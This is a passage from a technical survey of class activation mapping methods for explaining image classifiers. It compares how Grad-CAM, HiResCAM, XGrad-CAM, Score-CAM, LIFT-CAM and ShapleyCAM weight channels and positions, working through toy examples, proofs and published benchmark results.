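where the bars denote averages and the covariance measures how far gradient and activation rise and fall together. The Grad-CAM map sums to the first term only. In the example this term is 4 · 1 · 1.5 = 6, and the covariance term supplies the missing 2. A better channel weight can restore the sum, which is what Fu and colleagues aimed for with XGrad-CAM, but with a single channel no weight can move the misplaced third out of the bottom row. With hundreds of channels, some set of weights might reproduce the right map because the errors of different channels cancel. Averaging the gradients does not search for such a set.

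### Multiplying position by position

HiResCAM leaves out the averaging step:

$$M_c^{\text{HiRes}}(x,y)=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}\,A_k(x,y).$$

In the example this gives

$$M^{\text{HiRes}}=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which sums to 8 and is zero in the bottom row.

Draelos and Carin prove that this is no accident of the numbers. If the head is one linear layer, the logit is

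$$S_c=\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\,A_k(x,y)+b_c ,$$

with a weight for each channel at each position. The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to $A_k(x,y)$ is $w_k^c(x,y)$. Inserting it into the formula for HiResCAM gives $\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)A_k(x,y)$, which is exactly the part of the logit that comes from position $(x,y)$. The map contains the very products that the network adds up to get its score. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where a prediction $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is explained by the two terms $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$.

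The unclipped map therefore sums to $S_c-b_c$, and deleting a position lowers the logit by exactly the map's value there. This means that completeness and both versions of sensitivity hold for positions, with empty feature maps as the baseline. The original CAM has the same properties for its narrower kind of head, and clipping and rescaling damage them in the same way here.

The difference between the two maps at any position is

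$$M_c^{\text{HiRes}}(x,y)-M_c^{\text{Grad-CAM}}(x,y)=\sum_k\left[\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}-\alpha_k^c\right]A_k(x,y),$$

where $\alpha_k^c$ is again the average gradient. The maps differ most where a channel is active and its gradient is far from the channel's average.

The proof applies only to the last convolutional layer, and only if a single linear layer follows it. For all other networks, including those with several dense layers, Draelos and Carin state that neither method is guaranteed to highlight only relevant positions. This is because, in a head with hidden layers, the gradient need not match the effect of removing an activation. For example, plain gradients violate sensitivity for $S=1-\max(0,1-a)$ at $a=2$ because the function is flat there, and HiResCAM also assigns 0 to the activation, although it produced the whole logit. Conversely, for $S=\max(0,a-1)+\max(0,1-a)$,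 the gradient at $a=2$ is 1, so HiResCAM assigns 2, although deleting the activation would leave the logit unchanged at 1.

Whatever the head, HiResCAM assigns zero to any position that the logit does not depend on, because the gradient there is zero for every image. Grad-CAM can assign a nonzero value to such a position, even when the head is a single linear layer.

### How far apart the maps are in trained networks

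The algebra does not show whether trained heads vary enough from position to position for the averaging to matter. Draelos and Carin tested this with their variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling. They took convolutional layers trained on ImageNet and trained the networks further on 7,087 photographs of 20 kinds of objects, from PASCAL VOC 2012 and an extension of it. On the 1,449 validation images, they measured the Euclidean distance between each map and the locations the model had used. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance per class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. For HiResCAM, it was 0 for every class on both networks.

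No experiment could have given a result other than that zero, because the "locations the model had used" are the products of weights and activations, which is also what HiResCAM computes. The figures for Grad-CAM are distances from HiResCAM. They show that the head weights of these trained networks vary with position, and that averaging those weights changes the map for every class. They are less informative about how badly the map would mislead a reader, since a slight brightening everywhere can produce the same distance as one wrong spot.

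Grad-CAM did slightly better than HiResCAM at covering objects. Draelos and Carin turned the maps into outlines, choosing the best threshold separately for each method, class and network, and compared them with outlines drawn by people. They scored each pair by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. Grad-CAM reached 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1% on the ResNet, compared with 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. One worked example suggests that Grad-CAM may have scored higher because the averaging gave more emphasis to a few channels that happened to cover more of the object. Draelos and Carin argue that such scores should never decide which explanation is correct.

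The error can also make the highlighted area smaller. In one of their pictures, Grad-CAM highlights only a potted plant, which suggests that the network recognised the plant without using its surroundings, while HiResCAM also highlights other parts of the scene. Someone checking the Grad-CAM map for shortcuts in the background would have been wrongly reassured.

Their medical examples show the opposite problem. On chest CT scans, a network called AxialNet detected two lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps lie over the lungs, but the Grad-CAM maps for the same network and scans highlight the body wall and the heart. A radiologist who saw only Grad-CAM might reject a sound model. These are selected cases, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

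### An untrained network that cannot use half the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the maps without assuming that weight times activation is the correct attribution. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, they built networks in which part of the image cannot influence the output, and checked whether the maps still highlight that part.

Their theorem concerns a small untrained network. It applies $V$ filters of size $k\times k$ to a greyscale image, which produces feature maps with $h\times w$ positions. A ReLU follows, then max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block and shrinks the grid to $h'\times w'$, and finally one linear layer computes the logit. The theorem assumes that

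- $h'$ is even and all weights for the lower half of the pooled grid are zero,
- the filter values and the remaining weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$,
- there are more than 20 filters.

The expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$, after clipping, is then at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2 ,$$

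where $m$ is the patch of the image under that position and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. This is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the linear layer cannot use.

The proof that Taimeskhanov and colleagues give is short and holds up. Each channel weight is a sum of $h'w'/2$ random numbers and as many zeros, divided by $hw$, so it follows a normal distribution with mean zero. For fixed filters, the raw map value at a position is a weighted sum of such numbers and also has mean zero. If a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ is clipped, its average becomes $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Writing $B_k$ for the activation of channel $k$ at the position after the ReLU, the expected value is

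$$\frac{\tau\sqrt{h'w'}}{2hw\sqrt\pi}\;\mathbb E\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k B_k^2}\,.$$

The last step replaces the remaining expectation with a lower bound, using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean. The number 20 is an artifact of this step. The exact expression is positive for any number of filters, and with many filters the bound is about 71% of it.

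The derivation also shows that the theorem is weaker than it sounds. The expected value is zero at every position before clipping, and becomes positive only because clipping gives any noise centred on zero a positive average. The same bound applies in the upper half, which the linear layer does use, so Grad-CAM has no special tendency to highlight unused positions. For an untrained network, the expected value depends on how bright a patch is, not on whether the head uses it. HiResCAM would be exactly zero throughout the lower half.

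Taimeskhanov and colleagues give two limitations, the focus on untrained networks and the single linear layer in the head. They justify studying untrained networks with theoretical work in which networks, in certain regimes, stay close to their starting weights during training. They also point out that a single linear layer has been the dominant choice of head since ResNet. But a standard ResNet pools its feature maps before that layer, so nobody could mask the weights for half of the positions, which means the theorem describes a kind of head that most of these networks do not have.

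### A trained network with a blind zone

The experiment on a trained network is more convincing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps have 14 × 14 positions and feed directly into a dense layer. In that layer, they fixed all weights for the bottom nine rows of positions at zero and trained the rest on ImageNet. Each position in the top five rows responds to a large window of the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24%) have no influence on the output. The network's most probable class was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% when no weights were fixed at zero, so it was still a reasonable classifier.

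They then made two sets of 100 pictures, one for each of 100 animal classes. Every picture contains two animals of the same class, one of them mostly or entirely in the blind zone:

- For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another.
- For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another, and cropped the result to fit.

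The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their measure of activity in the blind zone, multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
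| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Each score is the norm of the map's bottom 54 rows (the square root of the sum of their squared values) divided by the norm of the whole map, so it is not a percentage of the map. A map that is equally bright everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49 on the table's scale. Squaring the ratio gives the blind zone's share of the sum of squares, which is 24% for the flat map and about 5% for a map with Grad-CAM's average score of 22.7. Grad-CAM therefore puts much less into the blind zone than a flat map would, but the right amount is zero because that region cannot affect the output.

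EigenCAM scores slightly worse than a flat map. It extracts the dominant pattern from the feature maps without using the class score, so it could not reflect the mask. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that keep the class score high when the image is multiplied by the map, but still scores 32.7.

The results for Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are the most informative, because these methods use no gradients yet perform about the same as Grad-CAM. This suggests that the main problem is using one weight for a whole channel, however that weight is computed. If a channel responds to fur and the upper animal makes that channel important, the map also highlights the lower animal's fur.

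HiResCAM, by contrast, was certain to give zero in the bottom nine rows of positions, because the mask makes the gradient vanish there and the head's three dense layers do not change that. Its map is dark over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% has no influence. This mismatch comes from enlarging the map as if each position represented only the pixels directly beneath it, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues count it as a flaw of HiResCAM.

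The same mismatch makes the measure understate how much the other methods highlight unused positions. The head cannot use nine of the 14 rows of positions, but the measure covers only the bottom 54 pixel rows, which correspond to the lowest three or four. It therefore leaves out anything Grad-CAM highlights in the other unused rows. In 2025 the three researchers published a short version, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, with the same theorem and results.

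### What this means for ordinary networks

The experiment makes the fault as visible as possible. It uses a classifier with nine rows of weights set to zero, which nobody would deploy, and images of two animals of the same class stacked so that one lies in a blind zone, which is rare in photographs. The scores in the table are therefore not estimates of how wrong Grad-CAM maps usually are. For an ordinary network, the size of the error depends on how much the gradients of active channels vary between positions.

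In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet or DenseNet with its usual head, the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it does not cause this fault. A large share of the Grad-CAM maps people make come from such layers. Maps from earlier layers of the same networks can still have the fault, because the layers in between can make the gradient vary from position to position.

Averaging is a clearer concern for object detectors. A detector such as Faster R-CNN draws boxes around objects and classifies each one, so a box's score depends mainly on the feature maps in and around it. Averaging the gradient over the entire grid would mix the values near the box with many that are close to zero, and multiplying whole channels by the result could highlight other objects in the image. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of aerial wildlife monitoring, uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM instead of Grad-CAM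 because they avoid this averaging, which matters when the animals are small and hard to see against the background.

Vision transformers raise the same issue. They often classify an image from a "class token", an extra vector that collects information from the patches in unequal proportions. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applies Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to the last block of such a network, DINOv2, after arranging its 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid. It then compares the maps with experts' outlines of retinal damage. This comparison can show which map locates the damage better, but not which is more faithful to the network.

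Sometimes the two maps hardly differ. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) computes both for classifiers that recognise malware from images of its code. It shows two samples with strikingly similar maps, calls the differences negligible, and uses only Grad-CAM from then on. This may be fine for those classifiers, but it is little evidence about others, because the similarity depends on the head. Both methods use the same gradients and activations, so the second map takes almost no extra computation. If the two disagree, the averaging has altered the map, and the choice of Grad-CAM's version needs to be justified.

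### Does averaging remove noise?

The one serious argument for averaging is that gradients are noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) observes that the derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel can fluctuate sharply with small changes to the image, and concludes that a local average of gradients is more meaningful than the gradient at a single point. If the 196 gradients of a 14 × 14 channel were independent noisy measurements of the same number, their average would have a fourteenth of the noise of a single gradient.

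But the gradients at different positions need not be readings of one number. In the toy example, the gradients 2, 2, 0 and 0 are the weights of a single linear layer, so all of the variation between them is real. Averaging helps to the extent that the variation is noise, and does harm to the extent that the head treats positions differently. The argument for averaging should be stronger for shallow layers, where the gradient has passed back through many more ReLUs.

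There is little evidence for averaging the gradient over positions. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the average gradient of each channel with the largest one, and the localisation error rose from 59.65% to 59.96%. They suggested that a maximum is less robust to noise than an average. The difference is small, and both versions use one weight per channel, so the test doesn't show whether keeping the gradients separate would be better.

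Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, come closer to the right comparison by testing LayerCAM against a version of Grad-CAM that also discards negative gradients, so the two methods differ only in the averaging. They used a VGG-16 and measured how well the maps overlapped with object outlines (intersection over union) on PASCAL VOC photographs and images of industrial surface defects.

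| Maps compared | Averaged gradients | Separate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, last stage only | 26.23% | 26.14% |
| Photographs, five stages combined | 26.87% | 30.83% |
| Surface defects, five stages combined | 33.01% | 28.92% |

In the last stage, averaging made almost no difference. When Dong and colleagues added maps from shallower stages, where averaging ought to help most, averaging did worse on photographs and better on defects. It doesn't make shallow maps good, since ordinary Grad-CAM reached 10.13% on photographs with the first stage alone, compared with 25.31% with the last. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report in *LayerCAM* that their maps, made without averaging, are reliable at different layers. All of these results concern how well the maps find objects, not how faithful they are to the model.

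Averaging can also reduce noise without mixing positions. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages the gradients over the copies, separately for each pixel. The same procedure would work for HiResCAM if we averaged the gradient at each position over the copies before multiplying it by the activation. A position that the head does not use would still get exactly zero, because its gradient is zero in every copy.

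## Choosing channel weights to satisfy axioms

Since 2019, researchers have proposed many alternatives to the averaged gradient as a channel weight, and some derived their formulas from the axioms. Most of these methods still multiply each whole feature map by a single number, which limits what a better formula can fix.

### Two conditions for every channel

Fu and colleagues derive XGrad-CAM from two conditions on the unclipped map. Let

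$$t_k=w_k\sum_{x,y}A_k(x,y),\qquad d_k=S_c(A)-S_c(A\setminus A_k).$$

Here $t_k$ is the total that the map assigns to channel $k$, and $d_k$ is the fall in the logit when that channel becomes zero everywhere. Conservation, their name for completeness, requires $\sum_k t_k=S_c$. The strict form of sensitivity requires $t_k=d_k$ for every channel. The two can conflict, so Fu and colleagues look for the weights that minimise the total violation:

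$$\varphi(w)=\Bigl|S_c-\sum_k t_k\Bigr|+\sum_k\bigl|d_k-t_k\bigr| .$$

To find these weights, they use a property of networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and max pooling. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the head is a linear function plus a constant. The logit is therefore

$$S_c(A)=\sum_k\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}A_k(x,y)+\varepsilon(A).$$

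The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the biases of all later layers, each multiplied by the gradient of the logit at its unit. If the head is one linear layer, $\varepsilon$ is the class's bias $b_c$. For the head $\max(0,a-1)$ at $a=2$, the score is 1 and gradient times activation is 2, so the remainder is −1.

The drop $d_k$ has a similar form. It equals gradient times activation, summed over channel $k$, plus a remainder $\zeta_k$. This second remainder arises because removing a channel can switch ReLUs further on, which changes the gradients of the other channels and the effect of the biases. Fu and colleagues ignore both remainders. Every term of $\varphi$ then vanishes if

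$$w_k=\frac{\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}A_k(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y}A_k(x,y)} .$$

This is still an average of the gradient, but positions where the channel is more active count for more. Like Grad-CAM, it needs one forward and one backward pass, and both methods took 0.021 seconds per image in Fu and colleagues' trials.

The one-channel example from the previous section has the feature map 3, 1, 2, 0 (read row by row), the head weights 2, 2, 0, 0 and the score 8. Its XGrad-CAM weight is 8/6, and the map is

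$$\frac86\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1.33\\2.67&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map sums to 8, and deleting the channel lowers the score by 8, so both conditions hold exactly. But a third of the map's total is still at the bottom left position, where the head has zero weight. The displayed picture is the same as Grad-CAM's.

### How large the remainders are

Fu and colleagues computed both remainders for 1,000 images in the last spatial layer of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, and found them small on average. Only the first three networks test the approximation, because Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 have a single linear layer after pooling, so $\zeta_k$ is zero for any image and $\varepsilon$ is a bias. On VGG-16, the sum of the XGrad-CAM map differed from the logit by 5.1% on average, compared with 30.3% for Grad-CAM.

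Shallower layers have more biases and ReLUs between their feature maps and the logit. Each intervening layer adds terms to $\varepsilon$, and deleting a channel can switch more ReLUs on or off. The remainders are therefore not guaranteed to be small, and Fu and colleagues justify dropping them only for deep layers.

The conservation condition also has a problem that no choice of weights can fix. If all feature maps are zero, every CAM map is zero too, but the biases may still produce a nonzero logit. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. Requiring the map to sum to $S_c(A)-S_c(0)$ instead of $S_c(A)$ avoids the problem here.

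Dividing by the channel's sum also causes problems if the activations can be negative. After a ReLU, the sum is zero only for a channel that is zero everywhere. Before the ReLU, positive and negative values can nearly cancel, which makes the weight very large. This probably explains a result by Cai, who measured the average drop, the relative loss of class probability when the map masks the image. With the feature maps that enter the pooling step of a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are identical, and both had a drop of 18.73%. With the output of the last convolution, before normalisation and ReLU, the drop was 20.03% for Grad-CAM but 48.36% for XGrad-CAM.

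Fu and colleagues also tested whether meeting the conditions makes the maps more useful. They masked the 20% of pixels with the highest map values and measured how much of the class probability VGG-16 lost. They then showed five people maps for 100 photographs, each containing objects of two classes, and asked which class each map highlighted.

| Method | Error in conservation | Error in sensitivity, per channel | Probability lost | Correct answers |
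|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.303 | 0.030 | 46.9% | 70.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 | 49.4% | 30.8% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.145 | 0 | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.051 | 0.008 | 49.1% | 70.2% |

Grad-CAM++ violates both conditions by far the most but has the best result in the masking test. Fu and colleagues discount that result because people could rarely tell which class the Grad-CAM++ maps were for, and they suggest that the violations may explain why. A simpler explanation is that Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. Cai found that several methods that clip before summing the channels highlight prominent objects whatever the class. Among the other three methods, violations of conservation differ by a factor of six, but people identified the class correctly about equally often.

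### Weights from forward passes

Ablation-CAM, which Saurabh Desai and Harish Ramaswamy proposed in 2020, measures $d_k$ directly by setting each channel to zero in turn and rerunning the rest of the network. Its original weight is $d_k/S_c$, the fraction of the score lost. Fu and colleagues instead divide $d_k$ by the channel's sum, so that $t_k=d_k$ and the strict rule holds exactly.

With this change, Ablation-CAM is also an exact solution to Fu and colleagues' minimisation problem. By the triangle inequality,

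$$\Bigl|S_c-\sum_k t_k\Bigr|+\sum_k|d_k-t_k|\;\ge\;\Bigl|S_c-\sum_k d_k\Bigr| ,$$

and the choice $t_k=d_k$ reaches this lower bound. XGrad-CAM is best understood as a fast approximation to it. Its error of 0.008 per channel looks negligible, but the objective adds this error over all 512 channels of the layer, which makes about 4 units of the logit. The approximation saves a lot of time, because Ablation-CAM took 0.735 seconds per image, 35 times as long.

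Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, also avoid gradients, but they change the image and not the feature maps. Their objection to gradients is that these can be noisy or vanish, and that a high Grad-CAM weight need not mean a large effect. In one of their pictures, the channel with the highest of three weights raised the class score the least when they used it as a mask. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image $X$, scales it to the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by the resulting mask $H_k$. The weight is

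$$C_k=S_c(X\circ H_k)-S_c(X_b),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{C_k}}{\sum_j e^{C_j}},$$

where $X_b$ is a baseline image and $\circ$ denotes multiplication pixel by pixel. The paper's definition uses $C_k$ itself as the weight, but its algorithm applies the softmax over channels.

This softmax has side effects that the paper doesn't discuss. The baseline score is the same for every channel, so it cancels, and the choice of baseline image makes no difference. All weights are positive, so a channel that counts against the class still adds to the map. For example, if one mask raises the logit by 3 and another lowers it by 1, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. If the feature maps come from a ReLU layer, the map is already nonnegative and clipping does nothing.

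Score-CAM also fails the dummy axiom for channels. A channel's mask lets through everything in its region, so $C_k$ measures how that part of the image affects the score, not how the channel affects it. If a channel responds to dogs but the head doesn't use that channel, its mask may still leave the dog visible, and the channel then gets a high weight.

Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 31.5% on 2,000 ImageNet images with a VGG-16, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Their method requires one forward pass through the whole network per channel. Cai reports that this takes more than 32 hours for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with a ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

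### Channels as players

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM test channels one at a time, which is misleading when channels depend on each other. *FD-CAM* (2022) makes this criticism and instead switches groups of channels off and on, then combines the results with gradient-based weights. Shapley's rule handles such dependence in a more principled way, by averaging each channel's effect over all orders in which the channels can be added.

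*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) sets each channel's weight to its Shapley value in a game where the channels are the players. The value of a coalition is the logit that the head computes when every channel outside the coalition is set to zero. These Shapley values are often called SHAP values, after a popular method for explaining models.

With 512 channels there are $2^{512}$ coalitions, too many to compute the Shapley values exactly for a general head. Jung and Oh's SHAP-CAM estimates them by adding the channels in random orders. Using more orders improved the maps in their masking tests. Going from one random order to 100 reduced the average drop from 22.93% to 16.71% on PASCAL VOC, but only from 28.16% to 27.48% on ImageNet.

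Their practical method, LIFT-CAM, replaces the sampling with DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass. DeepLIFT compares the activation of every unit with its value for a reference input, here all-zero feature maps. If the input of a ReLU has moved from $z_0$ to $z$, DeepLIFT uses the ratio

$$\frac{\max(0,z)-\max(0,z_0)}{z-z_0}$$

in place of the gradient. It multiplies these ratios backwards through the head and obtains a contribution $C_k(x,y)$ for each activation. LIFT-CAM's weight is the sum over the channel:

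$$\alpha_k=\sum_{x,y}C_k(x,y),\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k=S_c(A)-S_c(0).$$

The ratio helps where a function has become flat. For example, $S=1-\max(0,1-a)$ is flat at $a=2$, so HiResCAM assigns the activation 0 there. As $a$ goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore ½, and DeepLIFT assigns the activation 1, which is the whole score.

A small head shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose two channels have one position each, with activations $a_1=2$ and $a_2=1$, and the score is $\max(0,a_1+a_2-2)=1$. If either activation is set to zero, the score is 0.

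| How each channel's share is computed | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation (XGrad-CAM) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Deletion (Ablation-CAM) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value (SHAP-CAM) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (LIFT-CAM) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

The attributions from XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM sum to more than the score. DeepLIFT's attributions sum to the score, but the channel with the larger activation gets more, although both channels are equally necessary.

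Nor does a correct sum guarantee the other axioms. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can be complete without being implementation invariant, and give as their example methods that replace gradients with finite differences in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT works this way. Consider the heads

$$\max(0,\;a_1-1-a_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max\bigl(0,\;\max(0,a_1-1)-a_2\bigr).$$

The two heads compute the same function for nonnegative activations. At $a_1=3$ and $a_2=1$, both give a score of 1, but DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the channels of the first head and 2 and −1 to those of the second. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both heads, since they depend only on the function a head computes.

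Jung and Oh prove in the supplementary material to their paper that LIFT-CAM's weights equal the Shapley values, up to a common factor, if the head is linear. Each channel then contributes the same amount whichever channels are already present, so its Shapley value requires no averaging. Ablation-CAM gives the same result for such heads but takes much more computation.

For VGG-16, whose head is not linear, each method's weights were compared with the estimates from 10,000 random orders. The average cosine similarity over 500 ImageNet images (1 means the weights are proportional) was 0.980 for LIFT-CAM, 0.972 for Ablation-CAM, 0.489 for Grad-CAM, 0.406 for XGrad-CAM and 0.195 for Score-CAM. LIFT-CAM's similarity fell to 0.924 and 0.879 for the two preceding convolutional layers, which have more ReLUs between them and the output.

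The low figure for XGrad-CAM comes at least partly from comparing different quantities. A SHAP value is a channel's whole contribution, whereas XGrad-CAM's weight is a contribution divided by the sum of the channel's activations. Multiplying the weight by that sum would make the two agree perfectly for any linear head.

In masking tests the differences were smaller. Over ten samples of 1,000 ImageNet images, the average drop was 27.94% for LIFT-CAM, 28.17% for Ablation-CAM, 28.33% for Score-CAM, 30.52% for XGrad-CAM and 32.07% for Grad-CAM. LIFT-CAM beat Ablation-CAM in all ten samples, so the tiny difference between them is probably real. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM was less than 4 points, compared with 16 in Wang and colleagues' test, which blacked out half the pixels in every image.

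Their results for ResNet-50 are harder to trust. They report an average drop of 15.80% for Grad-CAM and 13.36% for XGrad-CAM on ImageNet, but Fu and colleagues proved that the two methods produce identical results from this network's last feature maps. At least one of the two figures must come from another layer or a faulty implementation.

### Different weights, same picture

In the one-channel example, the channel contributes the entire score, so LIFT-CAM gives it a weight of 8. LIFT-CAM's weights are complete, as Jung and Oh promise, but the map multiplies this weight by the feature map, so its values sum to 48 rather than 8.

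| Method | Weight | Map | Sum of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 6 |
| Ablation-CAM (original weight) | 1 | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 6 |
| Score-CAM | 1 | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.33 | 4, 1.33, 2.67, 0 | 8 |
| LIFT-CAM | 8 | 24, 8, 16, 0 | 48 |
| HiResCAM | one per position | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 8 |

After rescaling, every map except HiResCAM's becomes 1, 0.33, 0.67, 0.

LIFT-CAM's map sums to 48 because the activations enter it twice. In Jung and Oh's linear model of the network, $\alpha_k$ multiplies a variable that is 1 if the channel is present and 0 if it is absent. The map instead multiplies $\alpha_k$ by the feature map, although $\alpha_k$ already reflects how strongly the channel responded. Dividing $\alpha_k$ by the sum of the channel's activations would fix this and would give XGrad-CAM for a linear head.

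With several channels, the double counting also changes the relative brightness of regions in the map. Suppose the head uses global average pooling, channel 1 is 4, 0, 0, 0 and channel 2 is 0, 0, 2, 2, and their weights for "dog" are 2 and 1. CAM and LIFT-CAM then both give the map 8, 0, 2, 2. Doubling channel 2's filter and bias and halving the channel's weight for every class leaves the logits unchanged for every image, because a ReLU passes on the factor of 2. The CAM map also stays the same, but LIFT-CAM now gives 8, 0, 4, 4, so the bottom row goes from a quarter of full brightness to half.

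The original Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM have the same defect, because their weights don't change when a channel is rescaled, but the feature maps they multiply do. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM are unaffected by this rescaling, because the gradient halves when the activation doubles.

For a linear head, one can arrange the contributions to the logit in a grid with a row for each channel and a column for each position, where each cell holds gradient times activation. Each row sums to a channel's contribution, and each column sums to a position's contribution. Conditions on channels constrain only the row sums. XGrad-CAM gets each row sum right but spreads it along the row in proportion to the activations, regardless of the original cell values. The resulting column sums, which form the map, can therefore be wrong at every position. HiResCAM uses the column sums of the original grid as its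 map.

Axioms that hold for channels therefore hold for positions only if each channel's gradient is the same wherever the channel is active, as it is with global average pooling. In that case, Grad-CAM already gives the right answer. Consistent with this, XGrad-CAM did no better than Grad-CAM in the blind-zone experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

### Positions as players

Cai's game has positions as players instead of channels. A coalition $T$ consists of the positions that keep their activations in all channels. Let $X$ be the list of all activations, $X_j$ the same list with zeros everywhere except at position $j$, and $U$ the output to explain. Cai approximates $U$ around the full feature maps, first with a straight line:

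$$U(X_T)\approx U(X)+U'(X)\,(X_T-X),$$

where $X_T$ keeps only the activations of the coalition. If position $j$ joins, the approximation rises by $U'(X)X_j$, whoever is already there. The Shapley value is therefore also $U'(X)X_j$, which is HiResCAM's value at position $j$.

The next approximation adds curvature through the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. It records how the gradient at one activation changes when another activation changes. After averaging over all coalitions, Cai obtains

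$$\phi_j\approx\Bigl(U'(X)-\tfrac12 HX\Bigr)X_j .$$

Intuitively, the factor is ½ because, averaged over all orders, half of the other positions are already present when position $j$ is added. The relevant gradient is therefore the one halfway between empty and full feature maps. If $U$ is quadratic, the expression in brackets is exactly the gradient at $X/2$. For $U=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), HiResCAM gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, but the output is 1. The correction subtracts ½ from each value, so they add up to the output.

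This correction is zero for the logit of an ordinary ReLU network, because the logit is piecewise linear in the activations and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. In Cai's experiments, $U$ is the ReST score, which is the logit plus the logarithm of the probability. In a ReLU network, all the curvature of this score comes from the logarithm, and it shrinks toward zero as the predicted probability of one class approaches 1.

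Cai's results fit this. The main comparison covers twelve networks on the full ImageNet validation set and uses ADCC, a score out of 100 that combines the average drop with measures of a map's stability and compactness. With the feature maps before pooling, the Hessian raised ADCC from 77.10 to 77.22 on ResNet-18, from 78.64 to 78.77 on ResNet-50 and from 78.14 to 78.25 on VGG-16. The average drop on ResNet-50 went from 13.84% to 13.85%. Cai takes this pattern as evidence that the second-order approximation gives more accurate explanations, but a reader could not see a difference this small.

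The Hessian correction made a large difference in Swin Transformers when the map came from a layer before the last attention step, where the head is strongly curved. ADCC rose from 27.44 to 48.44 on Swin-B and from 28.99 to 40.63 on Swin-T. Maps with random channel weights scored 48.24 and 46.54, so the corrected maps were about as good as random ones on Swin-B and worse on Swin-T.

Cai presents several versions of the formula. The one named ShapleyCAM averages the corrected gradients over positions, as Grad-CAM does, so its values are no longer the Shapley values from the derivation unless the gradients were already uniform. For the logit in the one-channel example, ShapleyCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM, while ShapleyCAM-H, which skips the averaging, gives the same map as HiResCAM. On VGG-16, where the averaging makes a difference, ShapleyCAM-H reached an ADCC of 78.49 and ShapleyCAM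 reached 78.25.

ShapleyCAM takes modest extra computation, because one more backward pass gives the product of the Hessian with $X$ without forming the whole matrix. On ResNet-50, it processed the validation set in 40 minutes.

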